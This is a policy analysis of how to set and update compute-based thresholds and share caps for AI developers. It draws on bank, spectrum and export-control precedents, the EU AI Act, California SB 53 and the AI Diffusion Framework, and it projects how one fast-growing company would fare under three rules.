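| Spectrum that counts toward the screen | 2014 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 8% |
| Liabilities of financial companies | 2015 to 2026 | 10% | 1% |
| US nominal economy, for bank surcharges | Since the end of 2012 | 91% | About 5% |
| World AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate | One year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 160% |

The spectrum total took twelve years to grow by the percentage that AI computing grows in about one year. Financial liabilities have grown by a smaller percentage since 2015 than AI computing grows in six weeks.

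Procedures that work well for banks would therefore be badly inaccurate for AI compute. If a regulator copied the Federal Reserve's method, it would average the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 2025, which gives about 13 million H100-equivalents, and use that figure from July 2026 to June 2027. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, a 10% limit would start at about 4% of the real total and fall to less than 2% by the end of that period.

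Counting is also much easier in the older cases. The FCC issues every spectrum license, so it already has a complete list of who holds what in each county. Banks can lie in their reports, but examiners inspect their books, and a foreign bank's liabilities count toward the merger limit only if they are in the United States. No agency has similar access to AI chips worldwide.

Method 1 comes closest, because its total covers banks in more than one country. It works because national supervisors collect the same data from the largest banks and share it. The total covers only a sample of large banks, not all the banking in the world. A compute regulator could likewise divide by the combined capacity of a published list of large owners. That would be easier to verify than a world total, but the percentages would mean something different. At the end of 2025, Google had about 25% of the world's AI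 computing, and about 35% of what the five largest American owners held. The total would still leave out countries that refused to share data.

A cap is also easier to justify for spectrum than for chips, because a carrier that buys a license takes it away from everyone else in that area. In 2014 the FCC worried that dominant carriers might buy low-frequency spectrum partly to keep it from their rivals. A company that buys up a year's supply of chips during a shortage may exclude others in much the same way, but the effect should fade as factories produce more.

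The spectrum cap and the cable limit restricted a company's size directly, and neither survived. The three rules still in force are less direct. The merger limit doesn't restrict internal growth, the surcharge makes size more expensive without forbidding it, and the spectrum screen only starts a review. A ceiling on a company's total computing would resemble the two rules that disappeared, while Greg Jensen's suggestion of extra supervision above 5% would be closer to the surcharge and the screen. Five American rules are too few to prove that direct caps can't last, especially as the FCC gave up the spectrum cap voluntarily and lost the cable limit for lack of evidence.

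## Ways to update a fixed number and to combine the two rules

The Federal Reserve left its coefficients for the biggest banks unchanged for more than a decade. AI changes too fast for a compute threshold to stay fixed that long, so anyone writing one needs to decide in advance how to update it. The law can let officials revise the number when they think it necessary, or it can contain a formula that leaves them little choice. It can also state a percentage of the world's computing and have a regulator convert that to an absolute number.

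| Design | Who moves the number | Data needed | How quickly | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by officials | An agency or legislature | Whatever evidence officials choose | Months to years | Nobody acts |
| Index | An agency, following a formula | A published measure of cost or efficiency | Usually once a year | The index is wrong or disputed |
| Line tied to the largest training run | Whoever trains the largest model | The size of that run | As soon as it becomes known | One unusual run moves the line for everyone |
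| Percentage converted to a number | An agency, following a formula | The world total | Every quarter at best | The total is out of date |

### Export limits on computer speed

American officials have been revising a computing threshold for export controls by hand since the early 1990s. Exporters needed a license to sell fast computers to many countries, and the government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In 1995 it announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a license for civilian customers in the third tier, which included China, India and Russia.

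| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The limit stayed the same for almost four years, then rose 27-fold in five steps over 30 months. Computer makers pressed for the increases because ordinary business machines kept reaching the limit.

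In 1997, Congress slowed the process. It made exporters notify the government before selling machines above a lower limit to these countries, and it made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that limit. In 2000, it shortened the wait to 60 days. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by 57% in 180 days and 16% in 60.

The unit, MTOPS, caused more trouble than the number. Buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster that outperformed a computer requiring a license. Largely for this reason, the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, called the system ineffective in December 2000. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops" and set the limit at 0.75. The new unit counted only 64-bit floating-point operations and weighted them by 0.9 for vector processors,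 which were common in scientific supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. A machine without vector processors therefore reached the limit at 2.5 trillion operations a second.

That unit suited scientific computing, but AI developers later moved to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. In October 2022 the department added controls on AI chips based on a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, so it scores about 15,800 either way. A compute cap could use this unit to avoid most arguments about precision.

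These officials did keep updating the number, but industry was pushing them to raise it. Companies will rarely push to lower a threshold that ought to fall as training methods improve. Anthropic, which wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25, is an exception.

### The European Commission's power to amend 10^25

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. The AI Act's *Article 51* requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. The Commission has said that it could change the value or add other thresholds.

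The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), worked with outside experts on six studies of these rules. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. How many models a threshold of 10^25 would cover was unknown, and the study's forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

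Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold every six months. The largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to set a number that still made sense after those runs had doubled in size. The regulator would also publish a non-binding forecast of later thresholds, so that a developer planning a run of two to six months wouldn't be surprised by new duties when it finished. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would also cover many old models.

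The study's argument for 10^26 is mostly about the regulator's workload and doesn't show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 are safe. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which makes the recommendation look riskier than it did in 2025. As a safeguard, the study notes that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

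Political pressure in Europe has also been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission planned to brief governments that September, and preferred to keep this separate from its wider simplification of digital law. The simplification it proposed in November didn't cover the threshold. Euronews (2025) quoted CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complaining of a missed opportunity.

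The Commission included a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The Commission has a faster procedure for changing the threshold than any legislature, but so far it has left the number at 10^25 FLOP.

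### California's yearly report

California's officials can only recommend changes to the state's thresholds. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Department of Technology must reassess the definitions in SB 53 every year, including the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and send recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several changes meant to satisfy opponents.

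The first report is due in 2027. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so even if the legislature accepted the first recommendations at once, a new number would probably not apply until January 2028.

It is also unclear whether the department should raise or lower the number. Orrick presents the yearly review as a way to keep the law's scope from widening as computing grows and more developers cross 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis of the same law (2025) links the review to efficient models that may be risky but stay below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make.

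### Indexing by formula

An index leaves officials much less room to delay. The law contains a formula, and an agency publishes the result each year:

new threshold = old threshold × (this year's index ÷ last year's index)

How the threshold changes depends on what the index follows. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027. The table shows where it would be three years later if, each year, computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold, the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold.

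| What the index follows | Yearly change | Threshold in January 2030 | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | × 1.3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | The cost of a run at the threshold |
| Size of the largest runs | × 4.5 | 9.1 × 10^27 | The distance from the largest run |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ÷ 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | The capability of a model at the threshold |
| Computing per dollar and efficiency together | × 1.3 ÷ 3 | 8.1 × 10^24 | Neither cost nor capability |

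Better hardware therefore raises the threshold, and better algorithms lower it.

Combining the two holds neither cost nor capability constant. If a run at the threshold costs $60 million in 2027, one in 2030 would cost about $2.2 million, which would bring much smaller companies under the law. The model at the threshold would also be more capable, equivalent to one trained with 2.2 × 10^26 operations using 2027 methods. Legislators have to decide whether they care about cost or capability and index the threshold to that.

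The AI Act leaves this choice open. Its amendment clause gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons to change the threshold, although the first is a reason to lower it and the second a reason to raise it. The stated aim of reflecting the state of the art suggests that the threshold should follow the most advanced models, which would have meant raising it in most years.

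Indexing to cost is practical because anyone can look up chip speeds and prices, though rental prices vary with demand. A legislature can get the same effect without a formula by writing the threshold in dollars, as California's vetoed SB 1047 partly did. Indexing to algorithmic efficiency is much harder. Assuming that efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of twofold would make the threshold 27 times lower after three years, and a company whose legal duties depended on that assumption would have a strong reason to sue.

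A legislature that wants the threshold to fall could instead write a schedule into the law, such as halving it every January until a review. The schedule would certainly be somewhat wrong, but developers would know the number years ahead and nobody could manipulate it. The law would also need cutoff dates, so that each new number applied only to models trained after it took effect. Otherwise a lower threshold would bring back the problem of old models that Erben and colleagues describe, though they warn that adding dates would complicate the rules considerably.

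### Lines tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning's frontier-connected thresholds, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, should keep the number of covered models roughly steady. No official has to update the threshold, but the developer with the largest model then determines it for all other developers.

Suppose the five largest runs in the world took 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 × 10^26 operations. A line set at a tenth of the largest run is 4 × 10^25, so all five models are covered. Then a well-funded but less skilled company trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations. The line rises to 5 × 10^26 and exempts all five earlier models, although their capabilities have not changed.

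Using the median of the five largest runs would prevent this. After the giant run, the top five would be 50, 4, 3, 3 and 2 × 10^26, so the median would be 3 × 10^26 and the line would be 3 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest following the overall trend in frontier training compute.

Either version requires the regulator to know how large the top runs were, and developers mostly keep this secret. If the regulator's estimate of the largest run were three times too high, the threshold would be too. Developers could report the figures confidentially, but Erben and colleagues worry that leading laboratories would choose what to disclose, and when, to influence the threshold. A laboratory could, for example, exaggerate its biggest run to exempt its smaller models.

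Even with better reporting, efficient models could still fall below the threshold. According to the study, this kind of threshold could fail if developers keep the same base models and improve them with additional training that uses little compute, or if algorithms improve faster than training runs grow. In 2025 the study found no sign that such training was replacing larger runs, and it rated rapid algorithmic progress as the more pressing concern. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures suggest that this concern was justified.

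### A percentage published as a number

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, turns a percentage into an absolute number, so a platform only has to compare its own user count with one published figure. The act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which was about 10% of the EU's population in 2020. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must reset the number to 10% of the new population, rounded to the nearest million.

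A regulator could treat a share cap the same way and publish, say, "2.2 million H100-equivalents" instead of "10%". It would have to publish on a schedule rather than wait for a 5% change, because the world's AI computing grows that much in about 19 days at 2.5-fold growth a year. The table is for a 10% cap and an assumed starting world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Each limit is 10% of the total that the regulator expects halfway through the period.

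| New limit every | First limit | Actual percentage at the start | Actual percentage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.2 million | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| Quarter | 2.2 million | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Month | 2.1 million | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Setting a new limit every quarter seems frequent enough, since the limit would then be off by no more than auditors' likely error in counting a company's chips. A limit set once a year would be lax in January and strict by December.

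The regulator would also have to be careful with averages. Platforms under the Digital Services Act report their average number of users over six months, which smooths out temporary jumps. But if a company's computing capacity grows fourfold a year, its six-month average is 28% below its current capacity. Averaging the world total over the same six months reduces the error in the company's share to about 10%, and averaging both over three months reduces it to about 5%.

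Companies order chips long before they receive them, so they need to know their future limits. The regulator could guarantee a minimum limit by assuming slow growth. Under a 10% cap, if it assumed that the world total would at least double from 20 million in a year, it could promise a limit of 4 million at the end of the year and raise this to 5 million if the total reached 50 million. The guarantee would also keep a company from breaking the law just because other owners scrapped their chips. If the total reached only 30 million, a company could lawfully hold 13% of it, but that would hardly be a disaster, and the regulator could correct it the following year.

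Platforms get four months to comply after the Commission designates them. The same grace period would be generous for a compute cap, because total world compute grows by 36% in four months. A company with 12% of the world's compute that stopped buying more would fall to 8.8% in that time. If growth slumped, its share would fall more slowly, and the regulator would need other remedies.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

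The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the most elaborate attempt to combine absolute numbers with percentages. It left the United States and 18 close allies largely free to buy AI chips and kept strict controls on countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The remaining countries, in a middle tier, faced several kinds of limit. The rule measured chips by processing speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, and the table converts its figures to H100 equivalents.

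| Who | Limit in the middle tier | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | About 50,000 H100s in total through 2027 | Absolute |
| A small buyer | About 1,700 H100s a year without a license, outside the country's total | Absolute |
| An approved "national" company | About 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027, rising in steps | Absolute, on a schedule |
| An approved "universal" company, based in the United States or an ally | 25% of its own AI computing across the tier, and 7% in any one country | Percentage |

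Universal companies based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their AI computing there.

Suppose an American cloud company had 4 million H100-equivalents. It could have put up to 1 million in middle-tier countries, including up to 280,000 in a single country. Apart from small orders, ordinary buyers in that country would have had to share 50,000. If the cloud company had doubled in size, its limit in that country would have risen to 560,000, while the limit for ordinary buyers would have stayed at 50,000. By the end of 2025, 50,000 H100s were 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, and a year later they are about 0.1%.

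The Framework therefore became more favorable to big American cloud companies each year. This was probably deliberate, because the administration wanted the most powerful AI infrastructure to stay under American or allied control. But mixed systems in general have the problem that an absolute limit and a percentage can start out in reasonable proportion and be far out of proportion two years later.

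The Framework also set a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than that would require a license, unless the developer had published them openly. The Bureau saw little point in restricting a closed model that was weaker than one anybody could download, so the threshold could rise as open models improved. This was a frontier-connected threshold, but it was tied to the best open model instead of the largest training run.

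Industry objected strongly to the Framework. Nvidia and Oracle both had sales at stake. Nvidia called the Framework misguided and said it would weaken American leadership, and Oracle predicted that much of the world market would go to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's criticism is perhaps more telling, because the company was well placed to use the percentage route. It complained that the middle tier included friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland, whose customers would doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers.

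The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the Framework, and a year for a few provisions. The Trump administration abandoned the Framework just before the 120 days ended, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the Bureau promised a replacement. No company ever had to prove that it was under 25% or 7%, so there is no evidence of how well the percentages would have worked.

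### Exports to China as a percentage of American sales

In January 2026 the Bureau used a much simpler percentage. It agreed to consider license applications for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, subject to several conditions. One condition capped a seller's shipments of a product to China at 50% of its sales of that product to American customers. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 300,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

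This percentage is easy to administer because both numbers come from the seller's own order book, so nobody has to estimate the world's computing capacity. The limit also adjusts immediately when sales rise.

A percentage cap based on current American sales would shrink as the H200 became less advanced and its export less worrying, because American customers buy fewer H200s as newer chips come out. Basing the cap on all sales since the chip's launch would avoid this. The cap also covers only exports, so it doesn't count chips that a Chinese company rents in another country. Nor does it stop any buyer from becoming dominant, since one Chinese company could in principle buy the whole allowance.

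### Tests of the company or the model

Some critics would replace compute thresholds with a different test. A Carnegie Endowment essay (June 2025) argued that frontier AI regulation should focus mainly on companies instead of individual models. The rules might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. Regulators would then examine how the company manages risk across all its work.

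Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The federal FRONTIER Act adds a spending test to its 10^26 FLOP threshold.

A company test works well for efficient models because it would cover Anthropic however few operations each Claude model took. It also exempts latecomers with modest budgets. But it misses a small team that makes someone else's open model dangerous, and it depends on company accounts, which American regulators may be unable to inspect in China. The dollar threshold would also need updating, since a run of 10^26 operations costs $60 million and $100 million doesn't pay for two.

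The Center for Data Innovation prefers that models be tested for dangerous capabilities. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, develop a definition based on those capabilities and update it regularly. Such testing comes closest to measuring what worries legislators, but it works only on finished models, and somebody would have to decide which of the thousands to test.

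Compute can help with that choice. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing each model's benchmark scores with its reported training compute and investigating models that score unusually well for their compute. The developer of such a model may have underreported its compute or found much better methods, and a regulator would want to know about either.

The tests also have to measure whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a developer whose models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53 but may still be risky. Federal tests found these models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American ones. That is a serious security weakness, but a model that is easy to hijack isn't necessarily capable of catastrophic harm, so the finding alone doesn't show that SB 53 should cover DeepSeek.

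Greg Jensen's 5% line could also help decide which companies a law covers. A law might apply to any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations or uses more than 5% of the world's AI compute. It could then keep covering OpenAI and Anthropic even if they never trained another model above 10^26 operations. A small laboratory with an unusually efficient method would still fall below both thresholds, and the only way to find out what its models could do would be to examine them.

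## One company under three rules, 2025 to 2028

A training threshold, a fixed limit on capacity and a share cap would affect the same fast-growing company very differently. The example below is an illustration, not a forecast. At the end of 2025, the world has 16 million working H100-equivalents, which is Epoch AI's reference estimate. The company uses 1.7 million of them, about as many as OpenAI did. Each year after that, the world's capacity triples and the company's quadruples.

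Those growth rates are close to the actual rates in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. Epoch AI also estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling the spending buys nearly four times the capacity.

The company's share of the world's capacity rises by a third each year, from 10.6% to 25.2% by the end of 2028. Two such companies would then have just over half. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach about that combined share if current trends continue. The trend can't last forever, since at this rate the company would have all of the world's capacity by late 2033.

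### The three rules

The rules are a reporting trigger for training runs above 10^26 operations, a fixed ceiling of 2.4 million H100-equivalents per company, and a share cap of 15%. The ceiling and the cap are equally strict at the start, because 2.4 million is 15% of the starting total of 16 million. Capacities in the table are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
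|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity | 16 | 48 | 144 | 432 |
| Company with no limit | 1.7 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 108.8 |
| Its share of the world | 10.6% | 14.2% | 18.9% | 25.2% |
| **10^26 training trigger** | | | | |
| Company's capacity | 1.7 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 108.8 |
| One 10^26 run, as a share of a year's computing | 0.47% | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.007% |
| **Fixed ceiling of 2.4 million** | | | | |
| Company's capacity | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
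| The ceiling as a share of the world | 15% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| **15% share cap** | | | | |
| Company's capacity if others buy the chips it gives up | 1.7 | 6.8 | 21.6 | 64.8 |
| Company's capacity if nobody buys them | 1.7 | 6.8 | 20.6 | 57.0 |

The training trigger never limits the company's size. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 1.7 million of them perform about 2.1 × 10^28. A training run that reaches the 10^26 threshold uses less than half a percent of that. After crossing the threshold, the company has to test its model and report on it, but it can still buy as many chips as it likes. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, so the company might not cross the threshold at all.

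The company reaches the fixed ceiling at the end of March 2026 and cannot grow further unless someone raises it. By the end of 2028 it has about 2% of the capacity it would have had without the rule.

The company reaches the share cap about a year later, in mid-March 2027. After that it grows about as fast as the rest of the world, and at the end of 2028 it has 60% of the compute it would have had without the cap (or 52% if nobody buys the chips it gives up).

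### Who buys the chips the company gives up

Without a limit, the company would have 27.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and everyone else would have 116.8 million. Under a 15% cap, the company could hold 21.6 million if other companies buy whatever it gives up, because the world total would stay at 144 million. If nobody does, the company could hold 20.6 million, which is 3/17 of what everyone else has.

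The difference is small in 2027 because the company gives up only about 4% of the world's chips, which other buyers would probably take. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Patel says a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million, and almost anyone can earn more than that by downloading an open model and running it for customers.

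By the end of 2028 it matters more whether others buy the chips that capped companies give up, particularly if the cap affects several companies. Suppose two companies follow the path in the table. Without a cap they would have 217.6 million H100-equivalents between them. If others buy everything the two give up, each may hold 64.8 million, but those buyers have to pay for 88 million, a fifth of the world total. If nobody buys them, each may hold only 45.9 million and the world has 29% less computing.

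Dwarkesh Podcast also gives a reason to doubt that others would buy everything. Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, far more than most buyers can, so he expects the leading laboratories to outbid everyone else. A cap would exclude the highest bidders and give chipmakers less reason to expand. But factory output takes years to respond to prices, so most of the lost production would probably come after 2028.

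### Slower growth and a wrong total

The world's capacity may be growing somewhat more slowly than threefold a year. In Epoch AI's latest figures, total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold.

Patel's figures give a similar answer. He suggests that the world might add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If this is added to the roughly 21 gigawatts that 16 million H100-equivalents need, and chips do a third more work per watt each year, total AI compute grows about 2.7-fold a year.

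The regulator may also have the wrong total. An error of 25% either way gives a range of 12 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. The table shows what happens if the error stays the same every year and others buy the chips the company gives up.

| World growth | Regulator's total | Company reaches the cap | Limit, end of 2027 | Limit, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Correct | March 2027 | 21.6 million | 64.8 million |
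| Threefold | 25% too high | December 2027 | 27.0 million | 81.0 million |
| Threefold | 25% too low | March 2026 | 16.2 million | 48.6 million |
| 2.5-fold | Correct | September 2026 | 15.0 million | 37.5 million |
| 2.5-fold | 25% too high | March 2027 | 18.8 million | 46.9 million |
| 2.5-fold | 25% too low | February 2026 | 11.3 million | 28.1 million |

The date is very sensitive to both assumptions. With threefold growth and a correct total, the company would reach the cap in March 2027. With 2.6-fold growth, it would reach it in October 2026. Underestimating the total by 25% brings the date forward by exactly a year, because the company's share then looks a third bigger than it is, and the real share takes a year to grow that much.

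The time until the company reaches the cap, in years, is:

ln(cap ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(company's growth ÷ world's growth)

The company's own growth therefore matters as much as the world's. OpenAI has forecast that its data centers will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If chips do a third more work per watt each year, the company's computing capacity would grow about 3.35-fold a year instead of fourfold. At that rate, it would reach a 15% share in early 2029 if the world's capacity triples each year, or in March 2027 if the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year.

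The company's starting figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI is about 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. If the company's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, it reaches the cap in April 2026 from the high end of that interval and in April 2028 from the low end. A law might also count the chips on which cloud partners run the company's models. If those chips add 10% to 25% to the company's total, the range in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it would reach the cap four to nine months earlier.

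The projection is therefore not a reliable guide to the year in which a 15% cap would start to matter, but it is more reliable about the other two rules. The training trigger doesn't depend on the world total, so in every test it still doesn't limit the company's size. The company also reaches the fixed ceiling in March 2026 whatever the rest of the world does. If the legislature had calculated 15% from a total that was 25% wrong, the ceiling would have been 1.8 or 3 million, and the company would have reached it between mid-January and the end of May 2026. By the end of 2028 the ceiling would be between 0.4% and 1.2% of the world's capacity.

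Even if growth is 2.5-fold, the total is 25% too low and nobody buys the spare chips, the share cap would still let the company have about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. That is more than seven times the fixed ceiling and more than ten times what the company started with.

### What each rule permits

A share cap lets every holder train models with far more than 10^26 operations. With 64.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, the company could perform 2 × 10^28 operations by using a tenth of its chips for one 90-day training run. That is 200 times the American threshold and about 40 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records.

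Much smaller holders could pass the threshold too. About 32,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 0.2% of the world's capacity at the start of the projection and less than 0.01% at the end. A share cap has no effect on anyone that small. If a model at that scale could be dangerous, governments would need another way to find it.

backslashN raises the same worry about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for international control of AI. The plan treats it as safe to publish better algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That gets harder as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become sufficient.

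A fixed threshold on training compute allows one company to own nearly all the world's chips. The company could use them only to serve customers, or it could train enormous models and file the required reports. Banning runs above the threshold instead of requiring reports wouldn't change this much. With 108.8 million H100-equivalents, the company could legally complete about 13,700 separate runs of just under 10^26 operations each in a year, and no rival could come close to matching its total compute.

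A fixed ceiling on capacity limits both the company's holdings and its largest model, though the limit on models is loose. If the company used all 2.4 million H100-equivalents for a single 90-day run, it could perform 7.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times as many as Grok 4 took. That would leave no capacity for its customers, so its largest runs would be smaller in practice.

The ceiling's effect on the industry changes much more than its effect on models. At the start, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents must be split among at least seven holders. The minimum rises to 20 holders at the end of 2026, 60 a year later and 180 by the end of 2028. If a legislature meant to limit each company to a seventh of the world's computing, its ceiling would, three years later, limit each to about half a percent.

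Probably fewer than 180 companies would be ready to run a data center business of that size by 2028, so investors would likely fund fewer chips and the world's capacity would stop tripling. If only 40 companies ever reached the ceiling, together they would have 96 million H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the projected total. People who want less AI computing might welcome this, but for those who only wanted to prevent a monopoly, the lost capacity would be a major drawback.

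### Changing the measure or the form

Adding a fourth rule, a training threshold set at one tenth of the largest run to date, makes it possible to vary what a rule measures separately from whether its limit is fixed or relative. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and that figure keeps growing at the same rate, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^27 by the end of 2028.

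The table shows each line at the end of 2025 and 2028. Training lines are percentages of what the company could compute in a year if its size were not limited, and capacity lines are percentages of the world's capacity.

| | Absolute number | Relative number |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 10^26 operations: 0.47%, then 0.007% | A tenth of the largest run: 0.23%, then 0.46% |
| **Capacity** | 2.4 million H100-equivalents: 15%, then 0.6% | 15% of the world: 15% throughout |

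Both absolute numbers shrink enormously compared with the computing around them, by a factor of 64 for training and 27 for capacity. Both relative numbers stay in roughly the same proportion. Replacing the 10^26 trigger with a relative one would therefore stop this shrinkage without any limit on chips. (If the largest training runs stopped growing, the relative training line would stop rising too, and would shrink in comparison with the company just as the fixed one does.)

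But neither training line restricts how many chips the company has, and both capacity lines do.

Limits set as a percentage of a company's own computing, like Larsen and Dean's 15% limit on capabilities research, don't restrict the company's size either. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require AI companies to use at least 70% of their own computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they mostly publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. For the company in the projection, 5% is 85,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 5.4 million at the end of 2028, more than three times its entire capacity at the start.

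The projection counts chips by user. If the rules counted them by owner, neither the ceiling nor the cap would restrict a company that rents nearly all its chips, as OpenAI does. This reliance on renting may not last. Patel says OpenAI is starting to build computing capacity with its own chips and Anthropic is buying chips from Google.

If crossing 15% brought extra supervision instead of a ban on further growth, the company would still cross it on the same day in March 2027, then grow to 25% by the end of 2028 under that supervision.
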